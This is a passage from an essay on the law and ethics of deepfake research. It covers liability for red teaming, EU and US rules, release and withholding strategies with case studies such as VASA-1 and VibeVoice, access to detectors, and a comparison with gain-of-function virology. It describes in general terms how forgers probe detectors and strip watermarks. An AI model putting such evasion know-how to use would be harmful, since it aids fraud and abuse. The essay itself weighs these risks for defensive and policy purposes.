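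The best argument against broad immunity is that abusers caught with illegal images could escape conviction by claiming to be safety testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for the company whose model they are testing or have a contract with it. That would keep out most impostors, but it would also exclude academics who want to test a model without the company's permission. Congress could protect independent researchers too if they worked in approved laboratories, with a written test plan and secure storage, which would resemble the British scheme.

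Pfefferkorn has also met the political objection that safer red teaming would help big technology companies when Congress should be punishing them. This objection is much weaker, because Congress can protect a company's tests while leaving it fully liable for what its released product does.

The main federal law on sexual fakes of adults is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Unlike the law in England and Wales, it punishes only publishing a fake or threatening to, not making one. It exempts disclosures made reasonably and in good faith for a legitimate scientific or educational purpose. A researcher who sent an example to a colleague for analysis might qualify, but one who posted it publicly would find it much harder to argue that the disclosure was reasonable.

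### Fakes that are not sexual

The laws on sexual fakes don't apply to an invented speech about taxes. In the European Union, however, the AI Act of 2024 requires people who use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. A breach can lead to a fine from a regulator but is not in itself a crime.

This duty is hard to meet in experiments on deception because viewers must receive the information by the time they first see the clip. A debriefing afterwards comes too late. A team could tell participants at the start that some clips will be fake without identifying them, but it is unclear whether this would satisfy the duty.

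The Act's research exemption covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and their output. A commercial voice cloner does not meet that description. A separate exemption covers research and development on systems before they reach the market, which doesn't help a psychologist who uses a finished product. A team that builds its own generator for research may therefore escape the labelling duty, while a team that uses an existing tool probably does not. This is perverse, because using an existing tool adds less to what abusers can do.

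Researchers may avoid the problem by inventing a politician. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Content showing an invented politician in an invented room may not meet this definition, but content showing that politician outside a real parliament might.

European data protection law applies earlier, when the team collects the politician's speeches. Recordings of an identifiable living person are personal data even if they are public. The team may not need the politician's consent, since a public university can often rely on its task of doing research in the public interest. But the team has to choose a legal basis before it starts, collect no more than it needs and keep the files secure. Political opinions get extra protection, though less when the person has plainly made them public,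 as politicians usually have.

The rules make it easier for researchers to reuse data collected for another purpose, and can excuse them from notifying everyone in a large dataset if that would take disproportionate effort. This could help a team building a dataset from 1,000 YouTube videos, but it helps much less with a study of one politician, who is easy to contact. The UK has its own version of these rules.

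Two proposals would give people more control over their likeness. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would let people sue over unauthorised digital replicas of their voice or appearance. It includes an exception for genuine scholarship. The same year, the Danish government proposed a change to copyright law that would stop others publishing realistic imitations of a person without consent until 50 years after the person's death. Its exceptions for parody and satire would not help a researcher whose clip is meant to be believed. The Danish proposal concerns publication, so it would matter more to a team that posts its clip than to one that shows it only in the laboratory.

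Election law can make an ordinary political fake a crime. In 2019 Texas made it an offence to create a deepfake video and have it published or distributed within 30 days of an election, if the person intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. A researcher who only wants to measure reactions lacks that intent, but would still be unwise to post a damaging clip shortly before an election, because a prosecutor might not recognise the difference.

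### The law and the imaginary study

The imaginary team can probably make its clip lawfully, as long as the clip isn't sexual. The team's legal position then depends on where it works and who sees the clip.

| Version of the study | Main legal problem | Does a research purpose help? |
|---|---|---|
| The team makes a political speech in England and shows it only to participants | Data protection rules; none of the offences above applies | Yes, it relaxes some of the data rules |
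| The team shows the same clip in the EU without a label | The AI Act's labelling duty | Probably only if the generator exists solely for research |
| The team posts the clip in Texas within 30 days of an election | A crime if the team means to injure the candidate or sway the vote | Only as evidence that the team had no such intent |
| The team makes a sexual clip of the politician in England without consent | A crime even if nobody sees it | Only if a court accepts research as a reasonable excuse |
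| The team publishes that sexual clip in the US | The TAKE IT DOWN Act | Only for a reasonable, good-faith scientific disclosure, which a public post is unlikely to be |

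## Publishing, restricting or withholding the results

The law forbids a few releases, such as that of an uncontrolled tool for making fake nudes in the UK, but leaves most of the choice to researchers. A team that has built a lawful voice cloner can let anyone download it, publish a paper without the code, or release nothing. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) sets out a way of thinking about this choice that is still useful, although most of the tools it discusses are out of date.

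### How a result reaches an abuser

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe three kinds, each of which helps a different sort of abuser. A product hazard is software that people can use for harm without modifying it, such as a free voice-cloning app. It mainly helps people who have little skill, or who want to cause trouble for fun and wouldn't work hard at it. A data hazard is detailed material, such as code, training data or a trained model, that helps people who have some technical ability but couldn't have done the research themselves. An attention hazard is the idea itself. A fraudster who had never thought of cloning a manager's voice might get the idea from a university's press release.

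Reducing one hazard can make another worse. Researchers can limit attention hazards by saying little about misuse, but phone companies may not stop callers from displaying false numbers until the public worries about cloned voices.

An abuser also has to get from hearing about a tool to profiting from it. Suppose a laboratory publishes a voice cloner. In the awareness stage, someone in a phone-scam gang has to notice it and convince whoever controls the money that it is worth trying. A gang that already edits audio will probably get through this stage sooner.

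To deploy a voice cloner, the gang then needs someone who can run the software, enough published detail to make it work, and a way around any watermark or consent check. A cloner suits a gang that already runs phone scams, because the rest of its operation can stay the same. The gang will keep using the cloner only if it is profitable and they can tell that it is. If banks quickly learn to detect the calls, the gang may go back to its old script.

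Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an access ratchet, because access is easy to widen and very hard to narrow. It also shows why a technique isn't necessarily safe just because nobody has misused it yet. Turning the technique into a usable product might take years or only a weekend of programming. For more than a year, generating a realistic face took some expertise. Then websites began offering generated faces to anyone, and people running fake accounts no longer needed stolen photographs, which investigators could trace with a reverse image search.

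Some harms are indirect. A political movement might use fakes to win power, then use that power to weaken the journalists and regulators who could expose the next fake. Ovadya and Whittlestone suspect that such harms matter more in the long run than direct ones. Because indirect harms are nearly impossible to trace to a particular release, a laboratory is unlikely to give them much weight.

### The options between open and closed

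Ovadya and Whittlestone object to treating release as a yes-or-no question, and divide it into what to release, when, and to whom.

A team can release a complete working system, source code, training data, a trained model, or only a paper, which can be more or less detailed. It can publish at once, on a fixed date, or after an event such as another group publishing the same technique, or it can reconsider every two months. It can also stage the release, putting out weaker versions first and stronger ones after checking for misuse. It can share with everyone, with people it approves one by one, with organisations that have passed an audit (an idea adapted from biosafety levels), or with a few laboratories it already trusts.

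A team can decide separately whether to publish, restrict or withhold each artifact. It might publish its paper immediately, send sample fakes to people who build detectors a week later, and withhold the trained model until it has seen what others release.

Running the model as an online service gives its makers more control than offering it for download. The voice-cloning company Lyrebird required users to speak particular phrases, so they couldn't simply upload a recording of somebody else. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, worked only with clients it had vetted. A service can also watermark everything it produces and keep a copy for reference. Ovadya and Whittlestone consider none of these measures reliable alone and recommend using several together.

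They also name four obstacles to holding research back. The composition problem is that two harmless-looking results can combine into something dangerous. The slow drip problem is that a field advances in such small steps that no single paper seems worth withholding. The conflation problem is that the legitimate goal can also be what an abuser wants. For example, a cloned voice that lets patients who have lost their speech sound like themselves again has to be good enough to fool their families. The defector problem is that some groups will publish what others have agreed to withhold, and may gain an advantage by doing so.

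Restraint can still help despite these obstacles, because a delay can give banks, platforms and detector builders time to prepare. But restraint can usually achieve only a delay, so a team needs some idea of how much a delay would help.

### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{added harm} = \text{months by which release advances misuse} \times \text{extra incidents a month} \times \text{loss per incident}$$

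Suppose that releasing a voice cloner gives fraudsters something they would otherwise have had to wait six months for. During that time they use it to commit 200 extra frauds a month, at an average loss of $5,000. These figures are invented, but they give

$$6 \times 200 \times \$5{,}000 = \$6\text{ million}$$

If somebody else would have released an equal tool in one month anyway, the added harm is only $1 million. The tool is just as dangerous, but the world would have gone without it for only a month.

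The estimate is easy to misuse. It should count only incidents that would not have happened without the new tool, so if fraudsters merely switch from an older cloner, the added harm may be close to zero even when the new tool turns up in hundreds of cases. The average loss can also mislead, because most attempts might earn nothing while one earns a great deal. A single fraud like the one that cost Arup $25 million would be more than four times the whole estimate. The formula also leaves out the harm done by a sexual deepfake or by deceiving a voter.

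This way of estimating harm also goes wrong when several teams use it separately. Suppose three laboratories have equally good cloners. Each expects another to publish within a month, so it estimates that its own release would add only one month of harm, or $1 million, and goes ahead. If all three had waited six months, they would have prevented $6 million in losses.

A team should subtract the defensive gains from the expected harm. If detector builders could use the released cloner to stop 50 frauds a month that they would otherwise miss, they would prevent $1.5 million in losses over six months, reducing the net harm to $4.5 million. The saving is also smaller in the one-month case, because defenders would soon have had an equally capable tool to study anyway. A team should count only the gains that require a public release. If sending sample recordings to detector builders would prevent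 the same frauds, preventing them is not a reason to publish the cloner.

### Four systems and what followed

Face2Face, a 2016 technique, changes a person's expressions in a video in real time. Its creators published their method but not their code. Three years later, Ovadya and Whittlestone observed that nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, which they thought made harmful use vastly less likely. This is the best of the four cases for withholding, though the missing code may not be the whole explanation. Abusers could already get free face-swapping software, and many may not have wanted anything else.

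Microsoft's VASA-1 turns one picture and a speech recording into a video of a talking head. Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it* reported in April 2024 that the company had no plans to release a demo, a product or further details of how it built the system. Apart from the Mona Lisa, the faces in its demonstration were invented.

*VASA-1* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) still disclosed a great deal, including the size of each network, the amount of training data and the training time, which was about ten days on a workstation with four graphics cards. It also reported that when part of the system was trained on a tenth of the data, the lips matched the sound about as well, but head movement and picture quality suffered. These details are useful to other scientists and to anyone planning a cheaper copy. Withholding the model did not prevent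 the paper from appearing at NeurIPS, a leading conference.

An open tool with a similar design appeared seven months later. *JoyVASA* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on LivePortrait, an existing facial reenactment system, by adding a network that generates facial and head movements from speech, much as VASA-1 does. The team trained that network on 5,578 video clips and published their code. This is an example of the composition problem, because one team supplied a way to animate a face and another supplied a design for driving it with sound.

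The new tool didn't fully match VASA-1, which Xu and colleagues ran at 40 frames a second on a desktop computer. Cao and colleagues listed real-time performance as future work. Still, Microsoft's decision probably kept this kind of tool from the public for seven months at most. Withholding the paper as well might have lengthened the delay, but other researchers would then have learned nothing from the work.

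The defensive value of VASA-1 is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues built a detector that distinguished its videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy, but a detector for a generator that nobody else has protects very few people. They also reported, without figures, that adding VASA-1 videos to the training data made general forgery detectors work better on varied fakes. Outsiders can benefit from that only if Microsoft shares the videos or the improved detectors. Sharing videos of invented faces with detector builders would have been a sensible compromise.

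Microsoft also withheld VALL-E 2, a voice cloner it presented in June 2024. Its *VALL-E Family* page describes the model as "purely a research project" with no plans for public access, and recommends that any real-world version check that the speaker approves and include a detector for synthetic speech. Meta had earlier held back a speech model until synthetic speech became easier to detect, according to The Stack.

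Fourteen months after presenting VALL-E 2, Microsoft itself released an open voice cloner, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025. It can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. On 5 September Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It didn't describe those uses in the project's news log (*VibeVoice*, 2025).

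Eleven days was plenty of time for people to make copies. Microsoft had disabled the online trial, but its own page still linked to the smaller speech model. In August 2026 anyone could still download a version of the larger one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with a short script for cloning a voice from a recording. The terms on Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* page prohibit imitating real people without their explicit, recorded consent, and prohibit live deepfake calls. The page also lists safeguards, including a spoken disclaimer, a watermark and a log of requests. But a log is little use against someone who runs the model on their own computer, and a user who controls the software can try to remove the other safeguards.

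Microsoft later released a smaller real-time speech model, for which it supplies a range of voices. This was nearly the reverse of a staged release, because the most capable version came out first.

| System | What its makers released | When a comparable open tool existed |
|---|---|---|
| Face2Face (2016) | A paper but no code | By November 2024 at the latest |
| VASA-1 (April 2024) | A paper and demonstration videos | November 2024 |
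| VALL-E 2 (June 2024) | A paper and audio samples | August 2025 at the latest |
| VibeVoice (August 2025) | Code and models, with the code withdrawn after 11 days | Immediately, as copies of VibeVoice |

The later tools are not exact equivalents, so the dates only roughly indicate how long withholding worked. They suggest that refusing to release a model can delay public access to similar tools by months, and sometimes longer, whereas withdrawing a model after release causes almost no delay. A company that has doubts about a voice cloner therefore needs to resolve them before releasing it.

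### What a gate on a dataset can do

Researchers often treat datasets more cautiously than papers and restrict access to them. In the simplest version, a user clicks to accept terms and the download starts. The terms might limit the files to non-commercial research and forbid users to pass them on.

A click-through gate does have some uses. Honest users learn what the makers allow, which could stop a student from putting a stranger's face in a public demonstration. The makers also gain grounds to complain if a company uses the files in a product, and a way to refuse that company the next version.

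A click-through licence doesn't screen out fraudsters, because anyone can accept the terms. Once a video has been downloaded, its makers can't recall it or stop someone from reposting it under another name. If a user trains a generator on the videos and shares only the generator, the makers may never find out.

Checking each applicant would keep out more people, but it is slow and researchers have no training in it. Ovadya and Whittlestone described laboratories searching for strangers on Google to try to work out whether they were malicious. Such searches tend to favour applicants from famous universities, since a doctoral student at a little-known institution may have almost no online record. Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed shared vetting systems so that laboratories wouldn't each have to investigate every applicant.

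Access restrictions should also cover the material most useful for misuse. The videos in SynthForensics, a 2026 collection of generated videos of people, are of limited use to a fraudster, who wants a fake of a particular person. The instructions for making them may be more useful, and Leotta and colleagues release the prompts, the settings and the lists of flaws they told each generator to avoid. In a comparison study, viewers preferred their videos to those in each of nine other collections 71% to 77% of the time. Someone with a free generator and a picture of their target could use those settings to make a better fake.

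Other researchers need the generators' settings to repeat the experiment. Releasing them would probably do little harm, because the developers had already published guidelines for using the generators. A team that still wants to restrict something should consider which file would save an abuser the most work, regardless of its size.

### Why wide access to detectors helps forgers

Releasing a detector can help forgers, even though it can't make a fake. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argue in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that the more accessible a detector becomes, the easier it is to evade. A forger can run a fake through it, alter the fake slightly and try again until it passes. A forger who also has the code and training data can see what the detector measures and which kinds of fake it wasn't trained on.

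They illustrate the problem with invented characters. A researcher publishes ways to beat detectors, hoping to make them stronger. A student adds the researcher's code to a free video editor to make funnier clips. A teenage bully uses the editor to make his schoolmates appear to say terrible things. He doesn't mind if a platform removes the clip after a few hours. The researcher and the student meant no harm, but together they moved the technique most of the way along the access ratchet.

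*Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) sets out six levels of access to deepfake detectors. The most open is to publish the code and training data, and the second is to offer an app that people run on their own computers. Both let a forger test fakes against the detector as many times as they like. The third is an online service open to everyone, whose operator can limit how often each person uses it. The fourth is a secured service for approved users, whose operator can suspend an account that submits hundreds of nearly identical pictures. At the fifth level, a journalist without access sends a suspicious clip to an organisation that has it. At the sixth, only the developers can use the detector.

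Withholding a detector does more harm than withholding a generator. Most people lose nothing they need if Microsoft keeps a talking-head generator to itself, but a company that keeps its best detector to itself hurts people who need it, including journalists, courts and human rights groups. Those outside rich countries lose the most, as they seldom know anyone at the company. A detector shared only with vetted users can also leak, because people copy software and hackers break into accounts.

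Sending in clips for analysis seems the best compromise for most newsrooms. It gives forgers few chances to test their fakes, and journalists get help from someone who knows how to interpret the result. But it is slow, which matters when a fake appears the night before an election. Large newsrooms will probably also need accounts on a secured service.

The right level of access also depends on how often an organisation will use the detector. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that experts can protect a detector if they use it only on a few recordings that might affect millions of people. A platform that scans every upload lets anyone probe its detector by posting test clips.

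### The case for openness

One drawback of restricting research, even when it prevents some abuse, is that other scientists can't check the results. Leotta and colleagues left commercial generators out of their dataset partly because nobody could reproduce work done with them. Similarly, outside laboratories can't test Microsoft's main argument that its VASA-1 research helps defenders, which is that the system's videos improve detectors.

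Restriction can also concentrate control. Jack Saunders, a researcher who compared VASA-1 with a similar system from Alibaba, accepted that Microsoft's approach prevents misuse in the short term. But in *Scale Is All You Need for Lip-Sync?* (2024), he warned that it leaves the power to make such videos with a few large companies, and predicted that academics would soon be unable to keep up. Microsoft has kept building on the system. In *VASA-3D*, Xu, Chen and colleagues used VASA-1's videos to train a model that turns a single portrait into a talking 3D head, again showing only invented people.

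The worry about control is reasonable, but JoyVASA is evidence against the prediction that withholding results gives a company a monopoly. Cao and colleagues needed a few thousand clips and modest hardware, although most of them also worked for a company. If outsiders can catch up in seven months, withholding gives a company only a short head start. It also delays abusers only briefly, which weakens the case for withholding.

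Ovadya and Whittlestone thought an independent body with standard procedures could reduce misuse without leaving the decision to a few laboratories. They added that better procedures might lead to more openness, because organisations unsure how to share something safely often withhold it.

Developers of deepfake software have for years used GitHub, the main site for sharing software code. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that in 2019 someone shared DeepNude there, a program that produced fake nudes and worked only on pictures of women. In April 2024 GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* suggested banning projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" using synthetic media for non-consensual intimate images or disinformation, while still allowing general-purpose tools.

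GitHub compared this with its rules on malicious software, which allow people to share potentially damaging code for security research. Defenders learn to block attacks by reading the code behind them. GitHub also argued that removing any code takes away something others could have learned from.

The proposal deals well with a program like DeepNude, which has hardly any other use. It does much less about general tools, because it depends on what a project is for and how its makers present it. It would not have kept VibeVoice off the site. A developer who wants to help abusers could also describe a face-swapping program in neutral terms and let users find the abusive uses themselves. The proposal is probably the most that a site can do without banning face swapping altogether, so the makers of general tools still have to decide for themselves what to release.

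### What open-source developers think they can control

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven people involved in one such tool, a popular face-swapping program. The project publicly opposes non-consensual pornography, but its licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose, which free-software advocates call "Freedom 0". Its leaders felt that this left them almost powerless, though one of those who complained had helped to choose the licence.

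Many interviewees thought restraint was futile. They argued that closing the project would only delay things, because the original face-swapping code, which came from an anonymous Reddit user, was already everywhere. Others compared themselves to paint manufacturers, who they said aren't to blame for offensive paintings.

The word "only" in that argument understates the value of delay. In the harm estimate, the benefit comes from delay, and six months of it could save a lot of people from fraud. The developers had a stronger argument when they said that users could easily find a rival program. If an equally good one is available today, closing the project doesn't delay abusers at all. But that reasoning doesn't apply to improvements the rivals lack, and the project's leaders were working to make its fakes more realistic.

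They had also considered adding a watermark or a filter to block pornography. Most thought this was pointless because anyone could delete it from the code. One leader feared that users would move to a copy of the program run by people with no ethical rules. Another participant disagreed. He said that a very good programmer could remove a filter, but that it would still stop many people who want to make abusive pornography, because they mostly just want the result and aren't interested in how the software works.

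He was probably right. A product hazard mainly helps people with little skill, and a safeguard can hinder them even if an expert could get around it. The fear of unfiltered copies is more serious, but someone would have to maintain such a copy and answer beginners' questions.

The leaders did withhold their own help. They banned people who asked for advice on making pornographic fakes, and beginners needed a lot of advice. But one leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, and ignored it because the reports helped him fix the software.

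Outside pressure seems to have achieved more than the licence could. After the press linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results and GitHub put its page behind a login. The project's leaders then cleared pornographic images from their discussion pages and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had required before it would remove the login.

Widder and colleagues chose this project because its developers were unusually willing to discuss ethics, and they caution against generalising from it. A rival project linked directly to a pornographic site, so other developers may well care less about ethics. The interviews help explain why openness works better against some harms than others. Anyone can inspect open code for bugs or hidden malware, and one participant recalled a closed face-swapping app that secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.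 Inspecting the code does not, however, show how people will use a program that works as intended.

### The imaginary team's clip, code and data

The imaginary team planned to publish its clip, its code and its data, and it should treat each of them differently.

Researchers can publicly post the participants' answers, with names and other identifying details removed, along with the code used to analyse them. Other researchers need the answers and the code to check the results, and neither helps anyone make a deepfake.

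The team made the clip with free tools, so abusers would learn very little from seeing them named in the paper. But if the team wrote a script that turns a portrait, a recording and some text into a finished video, publishing it would let others do several fiddly steps in one. The script would be a product hazard with almost no scientific value, because the study is about voters' reactions. The paper can describe the steps, and the team can show the script to reviewers who ask.

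If the politician agreed to publication, the team can post the clip with a label across the picture that is hard to crop out. If the politician agreed only to the experiment, the team can publish the transcript and offer to show the clip to new participants on behalf of other laboratories. A laboratory that wants to repeat the study would send its questionnaire, and the team would run the session with fresh ethics approval and the same debriefing. Nobody outside the team would hold a copy of the fake, but the sessions would take the team time, and other laboratories would have to trust it to run them properly.

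## The comparison with gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research here means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous. Since 2011, biologists have argued over whether outsiders should step in before a scientist creates something dangerous in order to study it. Decisions about releasing a deepfake come later, after a team has made it. Some writers on deepfakes have borrowed rules and vocabulary from the gain-of-function debate, but only part of the comparison holds.

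### From the ferret experiments to a funding ban

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations, then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it adapted. Kawaoka's team combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus. Neither virus killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature, but the same information might help someone start a pandemic.

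In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat them. The next month 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on such experiments, but it lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both journals then published the papers in full.

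In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on the flu, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such work before paying for it.

A 2024 policy merged this review with separate rules for other dual-use research in biology. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy vastly expanded the number of pathogens, toxins and types of experiment needing review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Reason (2025)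 reported that they missed the deadline.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to detect. The ban covers any experiment that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. An independent body must review any experiment that might fit that description before an agency can fund it. Scientists must declare in writing whether their project qualifies, and those who make a false declaration can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

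Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. As of early December, neither appears to be in place. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until both existed. So the government will not fund research it considers clearly dangerous, and research that might be dangerous is on hold.

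Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation worry about the policy's vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A Chinese-language account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The account also quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict.

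### The argument that carries over

Sometimes scientists can learn what they need only by making the dangerous thing. But doing so puts other people at risk, so the benefit has to be one that safer work can't supply. If $B$ is the expected benefit of a study and $R$ is its expected harm, the dangerous version is justified only when

$$B_{\text{dangerous}} - B_{\text{safer}} > R_{\text{dangerous}} - R_{\text{safer}}$$

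This test is stricter than asking whether a study does more good than harm. Researchers might learn a great deal about voters from a convincing fake of a politician, but if they could learn nearly as much from a fake of a consenting actor, only the small difference counts in favour of faking the politician.

Somebody also has to make this judgement before the work begins. By the time the advisory board considered the ferret papers, the viruses already existed in two laboratories and Fouchier had described the work at a conference. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* argues that debates about such experiments nearly always come too late, because it is almost impossible to control information after publication.

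People outside the research team should judge its projects, because the researchers get the papers and grants while strangers bear most of the risk. *The dual use of research ethics committees* argues that professional self-governance does not adequately protect biosecurity, and there is no obvious reason to expect computer scientists to be better at judging their own projects.

The main objection is that advance review delays harmless research along with the dangerous kind, and the paused tuberculosis projects suggest that this is a real problem. Review of deepfake research should therefore be limited to a narrow set of cases. A funder could require outside review when a team wants to depict a real person without consent, or to build a generator that can do something no available tool can. Most deepfake studies would do neither. Reviewers would also have to work quickly, because a company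 could release a better generator within the 90 days that the US policy allows the new body.

One smaller rule in the US policy is worth copying. Scientists whose experiment unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous must stop at once and tell their funder within 24 hours. If a team trying to improve lip movement found that its videos now fooled every available detector, it could likewise stop and get advice before posting the code.

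### Where lighter rules make sense

A pathogen can escape without anyone intending it. A technician breathes it in, feels well and goes home. What happens next depends on $R_0$, the average number of people each case infects at the start of an outbreak. If $R_0$ is below 1, one infected person leads on average to a total of

$$\frac{1}{1-R_0}$$

cases, including their own. At 0.8, the average outbreak is five people. Above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity or control measures stop it. An experiment that raised a virus from 0.8 to 1.2 would make it only 50% more infectious but might turn a handful of cases into a pandemic.

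A leaked deepfake, like an escaped pathogen, can spread quickly, but people have to choose to share it, and platforms can remove copies. A leaked generator does nothing until someone uses it. Accidents still matter, especially if the clip is sexual or defamatory, but a laboratory doesn't need to treat every fake as a potential global disaster.

The possible harm from a deepfake study is also much smaller. Scientists have reconstructed the virus that caused the 1918 flu, which killed between 20 and 50 million people. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* warns that pathogens engineered to be more transmissible or virulent may cause the largest biological catastrophes. Even a tiny risk of such harm is serious. If an experiment had a one in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that killed 20 million people, the expected toll would be 200 deaths. That probability is invented, and experts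 disagree widely about the real ones, but no single deepfake study plausibly carries a comparable risk.

Deepfake harms are usually smaller and more frequent than those from gain-of-function research, so regulators can learn from early cases and tighten the rules. They can't sensibly take this approach to gain-of-function experiments, because the early cases could be pandemics. This difference is a good reason to allow staged release of a deepfake generator, though not of a virus.

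The harm from one release of a deepfake model is limited in scale, but the release is about as hard to undo as publishing a dangerous virus's genome. Microsoft withdrew its VibeVoice code after 11 days, but the model stayed in circulation. Some of the harm may also be permanent. A bank can sometimes recover stolen money, and a good correction can change what people believe, but a victim of a sexual deepfake may never get every copy removed.

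The number of people who could misuse a result also matters. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* points out that anyone hoping to turn a single piece of biological research into a weapon faces intangible barriers. Growing and handling viruses takes practical skill that can't be learned from a paper, but anyone with a laptop can clone a voice. This ease of access favours lighter rules for a study that uses existing tools, because stopping the study wouldn't keep those tools from abusers, but stricter rules for releasing a new capability, because so many people could use it immediately.

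### Where stricter rules make sense

Research on dangerous microbes is tolerable largely because laboratories can physically contain them. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how laboratories sort microbes into risk groups, from microbes that staff can handle on an open bench to ones like Ebola that require airlocks and special clothing. A safety officer enforces the rules, and outside auditors may arrive unannounced. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that machine-learning researchers could adapt some of these practices, but caution that they did not assess how well the practices work in biology.

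A deepfake laboratory can contain its material far more cheaply than a gain-of-function laboratory can. It needs an encrypted computer with no internet connection, someone responsible for it, and a date for deleting the files. This is a good argument for containment, but containment stops working once the team publishes the files. A downloaded generator is itself the dangerous material, while someone who reads about the H5N1 mutations still needs a laboratory and the skill to make the virus.

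The US policy relies on this difference between information and organisms. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even software that designs new pathogens, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved. The full controls apply when a project plans to create or modify the pathogen itself. A similar exemption for deepfakes would cover the whole field, since building a generator is entirely computational. Rules for deepfakes therefore have to control software more tightly than the biological rules do.

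Deepfakes also have identifiable victims. An escaped flu virus could infect anyone, so Fouchier had no specific person to ask for permission. The imaginary team knows whose face it wants to use and can ask the politician's office. This favours a consent requirement, for which virology has no real equivalent. Perfect containment would answer most objections to a ferret experiment, but someone who thinks that making the fake itself wrongs the politician would still object to a deepfake that never left the laboratory.

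### What public funders can reach

The 2014 pause was effective because gain-of-function research depended heavily on public money. The National Institutes of Health had funded both ferret studies. Even so, the U.S. Government concedes in its new policy that stopping all such research would take legislation. Universities and companies that receive federal life-science money must report dangerous work they do with other funds, but an institution that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. The rules for synthetic DNA orders have the same gap, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress has to close it.

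That gap would be much larger for deepfakes. Companies build many of the best generators with their own money, and volunteers maintain popular face-swapping tools with almost no funding. A funding ban would mostly affect universities, which already have ethics boards and often study tools that others have released. Public funders should still refuse to pay for needlessly dangerous projects, but a rule meant to keep new capabilities from abusers has to apply to companies too, and that requires a law.

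### The imaginary study under the 2017 criteria

The 2017 framework covers only pathogens, but most of its eight criteria could also be applied to deepfake research. They were the US government's most detailed attempt to define when creating a danger is acceptable.

| What the 2017 framework required | Applied to the politician's clip |
|---|---|
| Independent experts judge the research scientifically sound | Experts check that 1,000 participants are enough to measure the expected effect |
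| The pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic | No direct equivalent; the nearest is that voters could plausibly meet a fake like this one |
| The benefits to society justify the risks | No answer, because the framework gives no way to weigh knowledge about voters against a politician's reputation |
| No equally effective method is less risky | The team must use an actor or an invented politician unless it is studying opinions voters already hold |
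| The team and its institution can work safely and respond quickly to accidents | The team needs secure storage and a plan for a leak, including who will contact the politician |
| The team will communicate the results responsibly | The paper can appear without the clip or the script that made it |
| The funding allows continuing oversight | No answer if the team uses free tools and has no grant |
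| The research is ethically justifiable | Reviewers must consider respect for persons, but nothing tells them whether the politician has to agree |

The requirement to show that no safer method would work is the most useful, because it would stop many versions of the study before anyone cloned a voice. The requirement to prepare for accidents is also valuable, and a team that thought of its clip as just another video file could easily overlook this.

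The criteria are much less useful on consent. Reviewers could approve the study because it is sound, secure and important without asking whether the politician objects.

The 2017 approach suits deepfakes better than the 2026 ban. A ban modelled on the new policy would probably cover any experiment that makes fakes harder to detect, since one of the policy's seven outcomes is helping a pathogen evade detection. That would prevent researchers from attacking their own detectors to find weaknesses, as Shahjahan and colleagues did. A footnote in the policy allows reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, but it's unclear how much this softens the ban. In the 2017 framework, weighing benefits against risks was an explicit part of the decision.

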